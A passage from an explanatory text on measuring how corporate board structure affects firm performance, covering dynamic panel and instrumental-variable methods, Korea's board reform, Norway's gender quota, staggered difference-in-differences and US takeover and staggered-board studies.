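|---|---|---|
| Static, without fixed effects | −0.0262* | −0.0266* |
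| Static, with fixed effects | −0.0261* | +0.0202* |
| Dynamic, without fixed effects | −0.0033 | +0.0061 |
| Dynamic, with fixed effects and instruments | +0.0183 | −0.0109 |

The static results for board size agree with Yermack's. Doubling board size is associated with a return on assets about 1.8 percentage points lower, with or without fixed effects. Controlling for past profit removes most of this difference. Wintoki and colleagues say that the coefficients on board size and independence both fell by over 90%, but in their published figures the board size coefficient fell by 87% and the independence coefficient changed sign. Neither remained significant.

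Some of the fall is mechanical, though. If a board has been the same size for years, its size already affected profits two and four years ago, and the dynamic regression counts that part of the effect as persistence in profit. The long-run effect of a permanent change is β divided by 1 − κ₁ − κ₂. Without fixed effects, the two κ values were 0.48 and 0.11, so the long-run coefficient on board size is −0.0033/0.41, or −0.008. That is less than a third of the static estimate, but its margin of error includes the static estimate.

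Adding fixed effects alone changes the coefficient on board independence from significantly negative to significantly positive. The same reversal had appeared in Yermack's study. Wintoki and colleagues attribute the negative coefficient to talented chief executives, who earn high profits and get less independent boards, as in Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model. Fixed effects remove stable differences in ability, but they also introduce the rebound from the four histories above, which biases the estimate upwards.

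This explanation fits the signs, but it may not account for the whole reversal, because boards responded only weakly to profit. A firm with a return on assets 10 percentage points higher later reduced its share of independent directors by about a quarter of a percentage point relative to otherwise similar firms. In a separate test of whether boards adjust to profit, Wintoki and colleagues found that current profit was significantly linked to future board size but not to future independence.

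### How an instrument works

The last row of the table relies on instruments. An instrumental variable moves governance but affects performance through no other route. Leaving out control variables, Atanasov and Black write the estimate as

β = Cov(z, y) / Cov(z, g),

where z is the instrument, g is governance and y is performance. In words, it is the effect of the instrument on performance divided by its effect on governance.

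Wintoki and colleagues mention one study with an unusually clear instrument. Bennedsen and colleagues (2007) studied how family succession affects the performance of Danish firms. They used the sex of the first-born child as the instrument, because families were more likely to keep control when that child was male. Suppose a first-born son raised the chance of a family successor by 10 percentage points, and profits in these families' firms were 0.5 points lower on average. If the child's sex affected profit only through the succession, a family successor would lower profit by 0.5/0.1, or 5 points. The argument is convincing because a child's sex is random and unlikely to affect a firm's sales or costs in other ways.

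Few governance instruments affect profit only through the board, and even a small direct effect on profit can badly distort the estimate when the instrument barely changes the board. Suppose a researcher uses a nearby airport as an instrument for the number of independent directors, since outsiders can reach meetings more easily. The airport adds 0.1 independent directors on average, and these directors have no effect on profit. But firms near airports also reach customers slightly more easily, which raises their return on assets by 0.2 percentage points. The estimate is 0.2/0.1, so each independent director seems to add 2 percentage points. If the airport had added two directors, the same flaw would have produced an estimate of only 0.1 percentage points. More data would not remove the error, because it comes from the airport's direct effect on profit.

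An instrument can therefore produce a more biased estimate than an ordinary regression. Larcker and Rusticus, who criticised the use of instruments in accounting research in 2010, explained that in large samples an instrument reduces bias only if its correlation with the unmeasured causes of profit is smaller than the product of two other correlations. These are the instrument's correlation with governance and governance's correlation with the same unmeasured causes. If they are 0.1 and 0.2, the instrument increases bias once its own correlation with the unmeasured causes exceeds 0.02, and nobody can check for a correlation that small with something unmeasured.

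Researchers can check in the data whether an instrument moves governance, but they have to argue that it affects performance only through governance, which Atanasov and Black call the "only through" condition. They think textbooks have probably encouraged the use of invalid instruments by usually stating this condition as a zero covariance with an unobserved error.

### A firm's own history as the instrument

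Wintoki and colleagues had no outside event to use, so they took their instruments from each firm's past. They first subtracted each firm's previous observation from its current one, which removes the fixed term η_i. They then used the firm's profit, board and other characteristics from six and eight years earlier as instruments for the current changes.

They give two reasons why past boards might work as instruments. First, a firm's past boards help predict how its current board changes. Second, a firm that chose its board six years ago couldn't have known about this year's surprises in profit. Once the regression includes profit from two and four years ago, anything older should affect current profit only through the board and the other characteristics in the regression.

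To use more of the information, they added a matching set of equations in levels, with past changes as instruments. This requires the further assumption that any link between a firm's fixed traits and its board stays constant over time. The method, known as system GMM (generalised method of moments), estimates the coefficients that make the unexplained part of profit as close to unrelated to the firm's history as possible.

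With this estimator, Wintoki and colleagues found no significant relation between profit and board size, independence, or whether the chief executive also chaired the board. They conclude that board structure has no causal relation to current performance, but their estimates are too imprecise to support this. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of doubling board size runs from a 4.5 percentage point fall in return on assets to a 7 point rise. For a 10 point increase in the share of independent directors, it runs from a 1.6 point fall to a 1.4 point rise. The average firm in the sample earned about 9% on its assets, so both intervals include effects large enough to matter to any board.

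Both intervals also contain the static estimates that the method was supposed to overturn. If the true coefficient on board size were the static estimate of −0.0262, a study with this much noise would have had only about a 9% chance of detecting it. The equivalent chance for board independence would have been about 6%. With statistical power this low, failing to detect an effect does not show that the effect is zero.

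In a more informative test from the same study, Wintoki and colleagues related profit to the board two years earlier, using a numerical correction for the bias in fixed effects. The interval for the effect of doubling board size runs from 0.5 points lower to 1.6 points higher, which excludes the static estimate of 1.8 points lower. But the test assumes that the earlier board was unrelated to later surprises in profit, and it leaves out any effect the board had already had on profit by then. The result is evidence against a large further harm from big boards, but a small harm or benefit remains possible.

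Wintoki and colleagues acknowledge that older instruments are less likely to affect current profit directly but also predict today's board less well. Instruments using values from only four years earlier failed a test of validity. Those using values from six and eight years earlier passed, but they scored 4.29 on a test of strength in the equations for changes, below the 4.37 needed to be confident that the remaining bias was less than 30% of the bias in an ordinary regression. The instruments did much better in the equations in levels, and Wintoki and colleagues concluded that weak instruments didn't explain their results.

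They also simulated firms in which an unmeasured factor, changing over time, affected both the board and profit, to check whether the standard validity tests would detect the resulting bias. With 1,000 firms, the tests missed biases of up to about 12% in more than 90% of simulations. One of the two tests almost never detected the bias, even when it approached 90%. The other improved with larger samples, but even with 2,000 firms it detected a 25% bias only about 40% of the time. Passing these tests is therefore only weak evidence that an estimate is unbiased.

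Wintoki and colleagues call natural experiments and carefully chosen outside instruments the "gold standard" and recommend their own method when neither is available. They also say they don't mean to suggest that governance is irrelevant. Their more secure finding is that the old correlations between governance and profit depend heavily on whether the regression includes past profit, which the MIT comparison of AI-savvy boards did not include.

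### Women on boards

*Women in the Boardroom and Their Impact on Governance and Performance* (Adams and Ferreira, 2008) shows how much an instrument can change an estimate. The study covers 1,939 US firms from 1996 to 2003 and first examines whether women behave differently as directors. Women were about 30% less likely than men to miss so many meetings that the firm had to report it, and men attended better when there were more women on the board. Firms with more women on the board were also more likely to replace the chief executive after poor share returns. These results suggest that boards with more women monitor management more closely.

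Closer monitoring need not raise profits, however. Directors who interfere more may get less information from managers, for example. Adams and Ferreira estimated the link between the share of women on the board and the logarithm of Tobin's q in four ways:

| Method | Coefficient | Implied change in q from 10 points more women |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | +0.221 | 2% higher |
| Fixed effects | −0.135 | 1% lower |
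| Fixed effects with an outside instrument | −5.924 | 45% lower |
| Past values as instruments | −1.895 | 17% lower |

The positive correlation, which earlier studies also found, turns negative when Adams and Ferreira compare each firm with itself over time. The same happens with return on assets. This is good evidence that the correlation came at least partly from differences between firms that appoint women and those that don't.

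It is much weaker evidence that women directors lower a firm's value. The fixed-effects estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and it could have the bias that Wintoki and colleagues describe. If firms appoint more women after good years, performance will tend to fall back just after they join. The estimate from past values is compatible with anything from a fall of more than half to a rise of about 60%, so it provides almost no evidence either way.

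The estimate from the outside instrument is hard to believe, because it implies that replacing one man with a woman on a board of ten would cut Tobin's q by almost half. The instrument was the share of a firm's male directors who sat on other boards that included women. Adams and Ferreira reasoned that boards recruit through personal contacts, so men who already work with women directors should bring more women in. In their data, though, going from none of the men holding such outside seats to all of them holding one raised the share of women by only 1.5 percentage points.

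The estimate therefore divides by 0.015, which multiplies any direct effect of the men's connections by about 67. Suppose that, for some other reason, q was 2% lower in firms whose men were all connected in this way than in firms with no connected men, perhaps because directors with several boards have less time for each. The estimate would then show q falling by about 13% for every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of women, even if women had no effect. The first stage passes the usual rule of thumb for a strong instrument, but that rule addresses a different problem and does not rule out a direct effect.

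Adams and Ferreira saw this danger and controlled for the number of outside board seats. They describe the results as robust because the estimates stayed negative and significant. But when they controlled for the men's outside seats, the coefficient for return on assets shrank by two-thirds, from −231 to −77, which suggests that the instrument had also been capturing something other than the effect of women directors. Even the smaller coefficient implies that raising women's share of directors by 10 percentage points would lower return on assets by nearly 8 percentage points, which is still implausible.

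Adams and Ferreira also found that the relationship depended on a firm's takeover defences, as measured by the index of Gompers, Ishii and Metrick. Having more women on the board was associated with a lower q at firms with few defences and a higher q at firms with many. The estimated effect turned positive at about 11 of the index's 24 provisions, and the average firm had about 9. They suggest that tougher monitoring helps where managers are otherwise secure but becomes excessive where shareholders already have strong rights. This explanation is sensible, but the pattern was significant only at the 10% level in the fixed-effects regressions, and they had no instrument for the index. They warn that compulsory quotas could harm well-governed firms, a prediction researchers could later test more directly using Norway's quota.

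### Why most governance instruments fail

Many other studies used instruments that plainly affect profit in several ways. Wintoki and colleagues list some of these studies. Agrawal and Knoeber (1996) used the size of a firm's assets, whether it was regulated, and whether a founder was involved. Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells (1998) used a firm's age and whether it belonged to a business group as instruments for board size. Regulation changes the prices a firm can charge, and a founder may run a firm differently from a hired manager. Age has similar problems, because older firms earned significantly less in the full estimate by Wintoki and colleagues, even after adjusting for their boards.

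The average governance of a firm's industry is easy to calculate, but using it as an instrument can mislead because firms in an industry share customers, technology and luck. The reasoning for using it is that firms imitate their peers, while the peers' committees have no direct effect on the firm's own profit. Newer studies of AI in companies use the industry's average AI adoption in the same way. Suppose AI committees have no effect on profit, but 60% of firms have one in booming industries, where firms earn a 12% return, and 20% have one elsewhere, where firms earn 9%. The method would divide the 3-point difference in return by the 40-point difference in adoption and give a false estimate that a committee adds 7.5 points to a firm's return.

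Leaving the firm itself out of the average doesn't solve this, because its peers are in the same boom. Nor does it help to control for everything that happens to an industry in a given year. If an industry has n firms whose governance scores add up to S, the average for the peers of a firm with score g is

(S − g)/(n − 1).

Within one industry and year, S and n are the same for every firm, so this average varies only with g. The instrument is then the firm's own governance with the sign reversed and the scale changed. If industries are similar in size, the result is essentially the same as that of the ordinary regression the researcher was trying to improve on.

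To see how common such problems are, Atanasov and Black went through 13,461 papers published in 22 journals between 2001 and 2011. They found 863 empirical studies that related corporate governance to firm value or some other outcome, but only a small minority had a convincing way to establish cause. Those mostly relied on an outside shock, usually a change in the law, such as a Korean reform that applied only to firms above a certain size. Across the survey, 75 papers used shocks of any kind. Atanasov and Black think a careful panel study can still give a clue to causation, and sometimes a strong one.

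A legal change can also serve as an instrument, because it changes governance at the firms it covers. But it is doubtful that the law meets the "only through" condition if those firms already differed from the others before it took effect. For example, if a recession follows a law aimed at large firms, those firms may respond to the recession differently from small ones. In *The Trouble with Instruments*, Atanasov and Black (2021) re-examined three studies of this kind that had seemed among the strongest. They argue that researchers need to show that the affected and unaffected firms were similar before the law.

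## Laws that forced firms to change their boards

A law that imposes the same rules on every firm of a certain kind avoids much of the selection problem, because the firms don't choose their own governance. South Korea introduced such rules in 1999, after the East Asian financial crisis. Companies with assets above 2 trillion won (about $2 billion) had to fill at least half of their board seats with outside directors (people from outside the company's management). They also had to set up an audit committee to oversee the accounts, with an outsider as chair and outsiders making up at least two-thirds of its members. In smaller companies, only a quarter of the directors had to be outsiders.

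The rules greatly changed large companies' boards. *The Effect of Board Structure on Firm Disclosure and Behavior* (Black, Kim and Nasev, 2020) reports that before the reform, almost no Korean company had a board on which half the members were outsiders, and that none had an audit committee. Reverse causation is unlikely, because the large companies opposed the reform.

### Comparing changes at two groups of firms

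In a 2012 study, Black and Kim found that large companies' share prices rose by about 30% relative to those of mid-sized companies, with assets of 0.5 to 2 trillion won, while the reform was going through in the second half of 1999. This is probably the strongest positive result in research on boards. It comes from a difference-in-differences design, which estimates

effect = (change at affected firms) − (change at unaffected firms).

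If large companies' shares had risen by 50% and mid-sized companies' by 20%, for example, the estimate would be 30 percentage points. The subtraction removes permanent differences between the groups, as fixed effects do, and anything that moved both groups equally, such as a general recovery from the crisis.

The subtraction doesn't remove the effects of other events that affected only one group. The method therefore assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, which is called the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the law, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before it.

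*State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker 2025) illustrates why this check matters with three patterns that produce the same estimate. The table below makes the same point with invented numbers. It shows the gap in return on assets, in percentage points, between affected and unaffected firms, for a law that takes effect at the start of year 4.

| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Average after minus average before |
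|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap opens with the law | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gap opens before the law | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Gap grows steadily | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Only the top row looks like the effect of a law. Simply comparing averages before and after the law can't distinguish the rows, so careful studies estimate the gap separately for each year.

Black and colleagues found misleading patterns in the Korean data. After the reform, large companies scored higher on an index of board procedures, such as holding regular meetings and evaluating directors. But their lead over smaller companies had been growing steadily since 1998, so the later increase may have been part of that trend. Large companies also wrote longer discussions of their results in their annual reports, but much of that increase came in 2004, which seems late for an effect of rules that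 were fully in force by 2001.

### Firms just above and below the cutoff

Mid-sized companies are an imperfect comparison group for large ones. Many large Korean companies belonged to family-controlled business groups called chaebol, which the government may have pressured in other ways after the crisis. Black and Kim tested whether this explained the rise in large companies' share prices. When they controlled for chaebol membership, having assets above the cutoff still predicted a rise in share price, while chaebol membership did not.

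A regression discontinuity design makes the groups more alike by comparing only firms near the cutoff. A company with assets of 2.1 trillion won is probably much like one with 1.9 trillion won, except that the stricter rules apply only to the larger one. Size may still matter a little within this range, so researchers estimate

y = α + δ·w + β·s + γ·w·s + ε.

Here y is the outcome, w is 1 for firms above the cutoff and 0 for firms below it, and s is the logarithm of the ratio of a firm's assets to the cutoff. The slope on size is β below the cutoff and β + γ above it. At the cutoff, s is zero, so δ measures any jump in the outcome there.

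The jump would be misleading if firms could choose their side of the cutoff, or if something else changed at the same size. Neither seems likely in Korea. The government first proposed a cutoff of 1 trillion won and raised it under political pressure from large companies, so 2 trillion won had no special economic meaning. Investors also reacted positively when the first proposal covered companies between 1 and 2 trillion won. Black and colleagues found no cluster of companies just below the final cutoff and only one that might have shrunk to escape the rules.

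The main weakness is that few companies were near the cutoff, with only about 50 having assets between 2 and 8 trillion won. When Black and colleagues used the discontinuity alone, the rise in Tobin's q became statistically insignificant once they adjusted for company size. They gave this result little weight because size and being above the cutoff are so closely related in such a narrow range that adjusting for size can absorb the effect of being above the cutoff. They preferred to combine the two methods and follow year-by-year changes at companies with assets between 0.5 and 8 trillion won.

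### What the Korean reform changed

Black and colleagues also applied weaker methods to the same companies to see what a researcher would have concluded without the combined design. The fixed-effects column below relates each outcome to a broad index of company governance. The other columns use the reform itself.

| Outcome | Fixed effects | Simple before-and-after difference-in-differences | Year by year, near the cutoff |
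|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to investors | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Tobin's q | Higher | Higher | Higher, then fading |
| Sales growth | Lower | Lower | Some evidence of a fall |
| Board procedures | Better | Better | No clear effect |
| Length of discussion in annual reports | Longer | Longer | No clear effect |
| Unusual accounting adjustments | Fewer | No effect | No clear effect |
| Capital investment | No effect | Lower | No clear effect |

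Simple difference-in-differences produced more apparent false positives than fixed effects did, even though it used an outside event. A natural experiment doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. Black and colleagues call these false positives "apparent" because nobody knows the true effects. The design near the cutoff also has the least statistical power, so it may have missed some real effects.

The reform's effect on profit is uncertain. Return on assets at large companies rose relative to that at smaller ones from 2002, which is consistent with a gradual benefit, but Black and colleagues found no significant change among companies near the cutoff.

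The evidence on market value is stronger, but it also weakens for companies near the cutoff. In a simple difference-in-differences comparison across all companies, q at large companies was about 15% higher after the reform. Because q also counts debt, that is roughly equivalent to a 30% rise in share prices if shares make up half of a company's total value. Near the cutoff, q jumped in the second half of 1999 and then gradually fell back, which Black and colleagues say somewhat reduces their confidence that the reform caused the rise.

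Share prices can rise without profits increasing if investors become less afraid of losing their part of those profits. A controlling family might, for example, make a listed company sell goods cheaply to another company the family owns. Black and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the reform raised the market value of companies at greater risk of such deals. If so, part of the gain to outside shareholders could have been a loss to the families.

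### Norway's quota for women directors

Norway's law required about 40% of directors at public limited companies to be women, at a time when women held only 9% of the seats. Ahern and Dittmar (2012) concluded in *The Changing of the Boards* that the quota caused share prices to fall significantly when it was announced and Tobin's q to drop sharply over the following years.

An event study tested the fall in share prices by checking whether abnormal returns around a piece of news differed from zero. It covered 94 companies over the five trading days centred on Friday, 22 February 2002, when the minister of trade and industry unexpectedly supported a quota in a newspaper interview. The average abnormal return was −2.57%. For companies with all-male boards, which had the most to change, abnormal returns were 3.5 percentage points lower than for companies with at least one woman on the board.

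But the minister withdrew this support the next day. Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited*, point out that the retraction appeared in Norway's main business newspaper on Saturday, so it could affect prices only from Monday, still within the five-day window. When they separated the days, Friday's average abnormal return was not significantly different from zero. Using Ahern and Dittmar's method, they found the significant loss on Monday, when the average was −1.99%. Investors had just learned that a quota was less likely, so the loss would suggest, if anything, that they had wanted one.

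Eckbo and colleagues also doubt that the quota caused the gap between the two groups of companies, because companies with all-male boards tended to be smaller. When the researchers sorted the same companies by revenue instead of by the number of women directors, the small companies did about 3 points worse than the large ones.

### Why 94 companies can count as nine

Monday's loss also became statistically insignificant once Eckbo and colleagues accounted for the fact that shares tend to move together. Suppose each company's five-day abnormal return has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If the returns are independent, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, and the average across 94 companies has a standard deviation of only 8/√94, or about 0.8 points. Chance alone would then produce an average at least as far from zero as −2.57% only about 0.2% of the time.

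But all 94 companies were exposed to the same Norwegian news that week. Ahern and Dittmar had subtracted the returns of US companies in the same industries, which wouldn't remove the effect of, say, a change in Norwegian interest rates. If N companies each have a standard deviation of σ and any two have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

σ·√((1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N).

Eckbo and colleagues give 0.10 as a typical correlation between returns on the Oslo stock exchange. With 94 companies, this makes the standard deviation 3.2 times what it would be if returns were independent. In the example, it rises from 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. Chance alone would then produce an average at least as far from zero as −2.57% in about a third of all five-day periods.

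The 94 companies then provide only as much information as about nine independent ones. Adding more companies barely helps, because even a thousand with the same correlation would provide less than ten independent ones would. The same problem arises whenever a law or ruling affects many firms on the same day.

Eckbo and colleagues solved it by treating the companies as a single portfolio and measuring how much the portfolio's abnormal return had fluctuated over the previous year. The portfolio's return over the five days was −2.2%, which was no longer significant, even for the companies with all-male boards. They also found no significant reaction to later news about the quota or difference in share returns up to April 2008, by which time every company had complied.

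Eckbo and colleagues rightly conclude that the evidence is consistent with the quota having no effect on value, but it may also be consistent with a moderate loss or gain. If the margin of error around −2.2% is wide enough to include zero, it also includes −4.4%.

The evidence for a long-run decline in q has a different problem. Ahern and Dittmar used the share of women on each board before the quota as an instrument, and estimated that q fell by about 20% at companies with all-male boards. But companies with more women directors were also larger, and the effect appeared only with the financial crisis. Eckbo and colleagues got similar results when they used company size as the instrument instead. Removing five large government-controlled companies, which had better access to capital in the crisis, made the effect statistically insignificant. The decline in q therefore probably had more to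 do with how companies of different sizes fared in the crisis than with the quota.

Adams and Ferreira had warned that quotas could harm well-governed firms. Norway was a plausible place to see such harm, since companies that didn't comply faced forced liquidation. The harm didn't clearly appear, perhaps partly because there were enough qualified candidates. Eckbo and colleagues cite research that found the new women directors were better educated and had more professional experience than the women who had served before the quota. The share of directors with chief executive experience also stayed at around 17%.

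### Board reforms in 41 countries

Studying many reforms should reduce the risk that a single coincidence explains the result. Fauver, Hung, Li and Taboada (2017) studied board reforms in 41 countries between 1990 and 2012. The reforms required or recommended measures such as independent directors, independent audit committees, or a chair who was not also the chief executive. Tobin's q rose by about 0.10 after a country's major reform, or by about 0.15 when the researchers used its first reform instead.

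Because the countries reformed in different years, this design is called staggered difference-in-differences. Baker, Larcker and Wang (2022) explain in *How much should we trust staggered difference-in-differences estimates?* that the usual regression can give a wrong answer in this setting, even if the timing of the reforms is random, because it uses countries that have already reformed as controls for countries that reform later.

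Suppose a reform raises average q by 0.1 in its first year and by 0.3 in its second, and nothing else affects q. Country A reforms at the start of year 2, country B at the start of year 3, and country C never does:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Country B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Country C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Between years 2 and 3, q rises by 0.1 in B and stays the same in C, so comparing B with C gives the right answer of 0.1. Over the same period, q rises by 0.2 in A because A's own reform is still taking effect, which makes A a bad control. Comparing B with A gives 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the reform seems to lower q even though it raised q in both countries.

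The usual regression mixes good and bad comparisons. With all three countries it estimates an effect of 0.10, although the average effect in the three country-years after a reform is 0.17. Without country C it estimates an effect of exactly zero.

The error can also overstate a gain. If A's gain had disappeared in year 3, its q would have fallen by 0.1 and B would seem to have gained 0.2. So if the effect of early reforms declined over time, bad comparisons could have inflated the gains that Fauver and co-authors found.

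The risk was especially high with these 41 countries, because all of them had reformed by 2007 and none was left as an untouched control. Baker and colleagues re-estimated the effects in two ways, both using only countries that had not yet reformed as controls. The first method estimated a separate effect for each group of countries that reformed in the same year and then averaged the effects. The second, a "stacked" regression, built a separate dataset for each reform year and analysed them all together. The table shows their estimates of the change in q, with standard errors in brackets and asterisks marking significance at the 5% level.

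| Method | Major reforms | First reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Usual regression | +0.110* (0.05) | +0.136* (0.07) |
| Separate effects, then averaged | +0.062 (0.135) | +0.116 (0.094) |
| Stacked regression | +0.063 (0.051) | +0.166* (0.055) |

Three of the four corrected estimates are insignificant. The stacked estimate for first reforms is significant, but q had been unusually low three years before these reforms and was already rising when they took effect. Countries may have introduced their first reforms after a period of low share prices, in which case some of the gain would be an ordinary recovery. Under both corrected methods, q was also significantly lower five years after a major reform.

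Even so, the corrected estimates are all positive, and the margin of error around each one includes the estimate from the usual regression. The correction makes the evidence for a gain much weaker than it had seemed, but it doesn't show that the reforms had no effect.

In *Re-Examining Board Reforms and Firm Value*, Fauver, Li and colleagues (2021) replied that Baker and colleagues had selectively changed the data and the models, which left Baker's tests with little power. Fauver and Li's team say these changes explain most of the loss of significance, even before any correction for bad comparisons. The gains remained significant in their own tests with corrected methods.

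The complaint about statistical power is partly fair, since one of the standard errors for major reforms is almost three times as large as in the usual regression. But one of the changes, leaving out control variables such as company characteristics, made little difference to the usual regression. The reply also relies on a new sample that adds Ivory Coast, Venezuela and Vietnam as controls. These countries never reformed, but it is doubtful that company values there would have moved in parallel with those in the other 41 countries. Baker and colleagues did not examine the new tests, so the dispute remains open.

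### US laws against hostile takeovers

Some laws have weakened the pressure on managers instead of adding oversight. In a hostile takeover, a bidder buys a company against its managers' wishes and may then replace them, so the threat of a takeover could keep managers working in shareholders' interests. Forty-three US states adopted at least 157 laws meant to make such bids harder after 1982. Researchers have paid most attention to business combination laws, which typically make a bidder who has bought more than a certain share of a company wait three to five years before merging with it.

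Each law applies to companies incorporated in the state that passed it, so researchers could compare companies under different states' laws. Karpoff and Wittry (2018) counted 81 papers that did this. In one of the most influential, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) found that managers protected by the laws raised wages and closed fewer old plants, and that their companies were less productive and less profitable.

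Legal scholars doubted these results because boards already had a stronger defence, the poison pill. It gives every shareholder except the bidder rights to extra shares, which shrinks the bidder's stake and makes a takeover prohibitively expensive. Delaware, where more than half of US public companies are incorporated, allowed poison pills in 1985, and a board can usually adopt one within a day. If managers could already stop any bid, the state laws gave them little extra protection.

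Karpoff and Wittry partly agreed. In their simpler regression, return on assets fell by 1.7 percentage points after a business combination law. The fall shrank to 0.8 points and became statistically insignificant once they accounted for other takeover laws and court decisions. But the laws still seemed to affect debt, overheads and growth in assets, so Karpoff and Wittry concluded that not all the earlier results were spurious. They also argued that adopting a poison pill has drawbacks for managers, which would mean the laws could still have some effect.

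Baker re-examined the same outcomes and found that the estimates from Karpoff and Wittry's simpler and fuller regressions did not differ significantly from each other, so the extra controls may have mattered less than they seemed to. Baker also corrected errors in the recorded state of incorporation that arise because a widely used database replaces a company's past state with its current one, but this changed the results little.

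A bigger problem was that when Baker estimated the gap between covered and uncovered companies year by year, its timing often didn't fit the claim that the laws had caused it. With methods that avoid bad comparisons, Baker found little evidence that the laws materially affected companies.

Repeated use of the same laws may help explain why so many papers found effects. If each of 81 papers tested five outcomes that the laws didn't affect, about 20 of the 405 tests would be significant by chance. Journals may also be more likely to publish significant results.

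The threat of a takeover could still affect how managers behave, despite Baker's findings. If the legal scholars are right, the laws barely changed that threat, so studying the laws couldn't show its effect.

### What a law's effect says about voluntary governance

A study of a governance law measures its effect at the firms it forced to change, which may differ from the firms that adopt the same governance voluntarily. Suppose an audit committee would raise yearly profit by $2 million at 30 firms out of 100 and lower it by $1 million at the other 70. If the 30 already have a committee, a law that requires one everywhere affects only the other 70. A good study of the law would then find an average loss of $1 million a year, even though committees raised profit at every firm that chose to have one.

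The Korean result is similarly limited to large companies, many of them family-controlled, that had almost no independent oversight before the reform. A company whose board is already mostly independent has little reason to expect a comparable gain from adding another committee.

Share prices rose when the law forced Korean companies to change their boards, which suggests that the old boards had not served outside shareholders well. This is evidence against the idea that firms always choose the governance best for their shareholders. The old boards may still have suited the controlling families, and the main business groups opposed the reform.

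Investors may trust a legally required committee more than a voluntary one, because a controlling family can abolish the voluntary one. A voluntary committee might therefore bring a smaller gain than the Korean estimate suggests.

In other cases, acting alone may be cheaper. Norway's quota made hundreds of companies look for women directors within a few years, whereas a company that recruited them voluntarily would have faced less competition for candidates. But a law also imposes costs on a firm's domestic rivals, which may make it easier for the firm to pass some of its own costs on to customers. These differences would also affect what a firm could learn about voluntary oversight from a study of an AI law.

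An average effect near zero, as in Norway, could mean that the law helped some firms and hurt others, or that it made no difference to any firm. The difference matters to a firm deciding whether to make the change voluntarily.

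## Court rulings and close shareholder votes

State takeover laws probably gave US managers little protection beyond the poison pill, but a staggered board gives them much more. A bidder can get past a poison pill by persuading shareholders to elect new directors who will cancel it. This takes one meeting if all directors are elected every year, but the bidder has to win at two annual meetings in a row if the board is staggered, because usually only a third of the directors face election each year.

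This delay could protect bad managers from shareholders who want to replace them. It could also help good managers invest in projects that take years to pay off, or hold out for a higher bid. Companies with staggered boards have long tended to have a lower Tobin's q, but selection could explain this, because a company with a low share price has more reason to protect itself from a cheap bid.

Most large investors oppose staggered boards. Proposals to end them won 82.7% support on average in 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (2026).

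### Two rulings that pushed in opposite directions

In 2010 Air Products was trying to buy Airgas, which had a staggered board of nine directors. At Airgas's annual meeting that September, Air Products won the three seats up for election. Shareholders also approved its proposal to hold the next annual meeting four months later, in January, when another three seats would come up. A Delaware court upheld the proposal on 8 October, but the state's Supreme Court reversed that decision on 23 November.

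For about six weeks, the first ruling weakened the staggered boards of other Delaware companies that held their meetings late in the year, but it did not affect companies that met early. *How Do Staggered Boards Affect Shareholder Value?* (Cohen and Wang, 2014; first published in 2013) compared 77 companies with staggered boards that met in September or later with 62 that met in March or earlier. Meeting dates mostly depended on when a company's accounting year ended, which the company had usually settled long before anyone thought of this tactic.

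Over the two trading days after the first ruling, the late-meeting companies' abnormal returns were 0.60 percentage points higher than the early-meeting companies'. Around the second ruling, they were 0.92 points lower. Both gaps suggest that investors thought staggered boards reduced value. To produce both gaps, unrelated news would have had to favor the late-meeting companies on the first date and the early-meeting companies on the second. Among companies without staggered boards, abnormal returns were almost the same for late and early meetings.

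The combined effect of 0.76 points was significant only at the 10% level. To allow for shares moving together, Cohen and Wang also calculated the same gaps for pairs of ordinary two-day periods earlier in 2010. Both gaps were at least as large, and in the same directions, in only 0.93% of the pairs. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because two independent results that each have a 10% chance of occurring will occur together 1% of the time. If the two periods are independent, the chance of getting any pair of results at least as unlikely as this one is about 5%.

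Cohen and Wang argue that the effect, if real, understates the full cost of a staggered board. Investors had partly expected the first ruling and may have expected an appeal to succeed, and the ruling only shortened the delay for a bidder.

### The dispute over a few small companies

Amihud and Stoyanov (2017), in *Do staggered boards harm shareholders?*, found that the result became insignificant when they excluded a few penny stocks, companies worth less than $10 million, or shares that didn't trade on an exchange. The 77 late-meeting companies provide only 154 returns over the two rulings, so one tiny stock that jumps 30% for unrelated reasons changes their average by about 0.2 percentage points, and four such jumps would be enough to produce the whole effect.

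Cohen and Wang (2017), in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*, replied that these exclusions happened to remove extreme returns mainly from one side. The effect was significant when they removed extreme returns from both sides. It was also significant when they excluded companies worth less than $500 million, or less than $1 billion, and when they broadened the group of affected companies.

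The reply answers the objection that only tiny companies drove the result well. It is less convincing on the choice of tests, since both sides chose theirs after the original results were known. But Amihud and Stoyanov's estimates mostly kept the same sign, and Amihud (2016), in *The Effect of Staggered Boards on Stock Value*, acknowledges that the test may have had too little statistical power. The rulings are therefore weak evidence that investors disliked staggered boards, and the challenge weakens that evidence but doesn't show that investors didn't care.

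### A law that imposed staggered boards

Massachusetts provides evidence in the other direction. In 1990 a British company made a hostile bid for Norton, a Massachusetts manufacturer, and the state legislature quickly passed a law to stop it. The law gave every company incorporated in the state a staggered board unless its directors opted out, and directors who opted out could opt back in at any time.

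Daines, Li and Wang (2021), in *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?*, compared 57 companies affected by the law with 114 companies from other states, matched by industry, size, age and ratio of book value to market value. Over the next seven years, q rose by an average of 14.3% at the affected companies relative to the others. The affected companies also spent more on research, obtained more patents and became more profitable. The gains were concentrated at companies that were young or did a lot of research. Daines and colleagues suggest that outsiders find such companies hard to judge, so managers may avoid good long-term projects if shareholders can remove them before the projects pay off.

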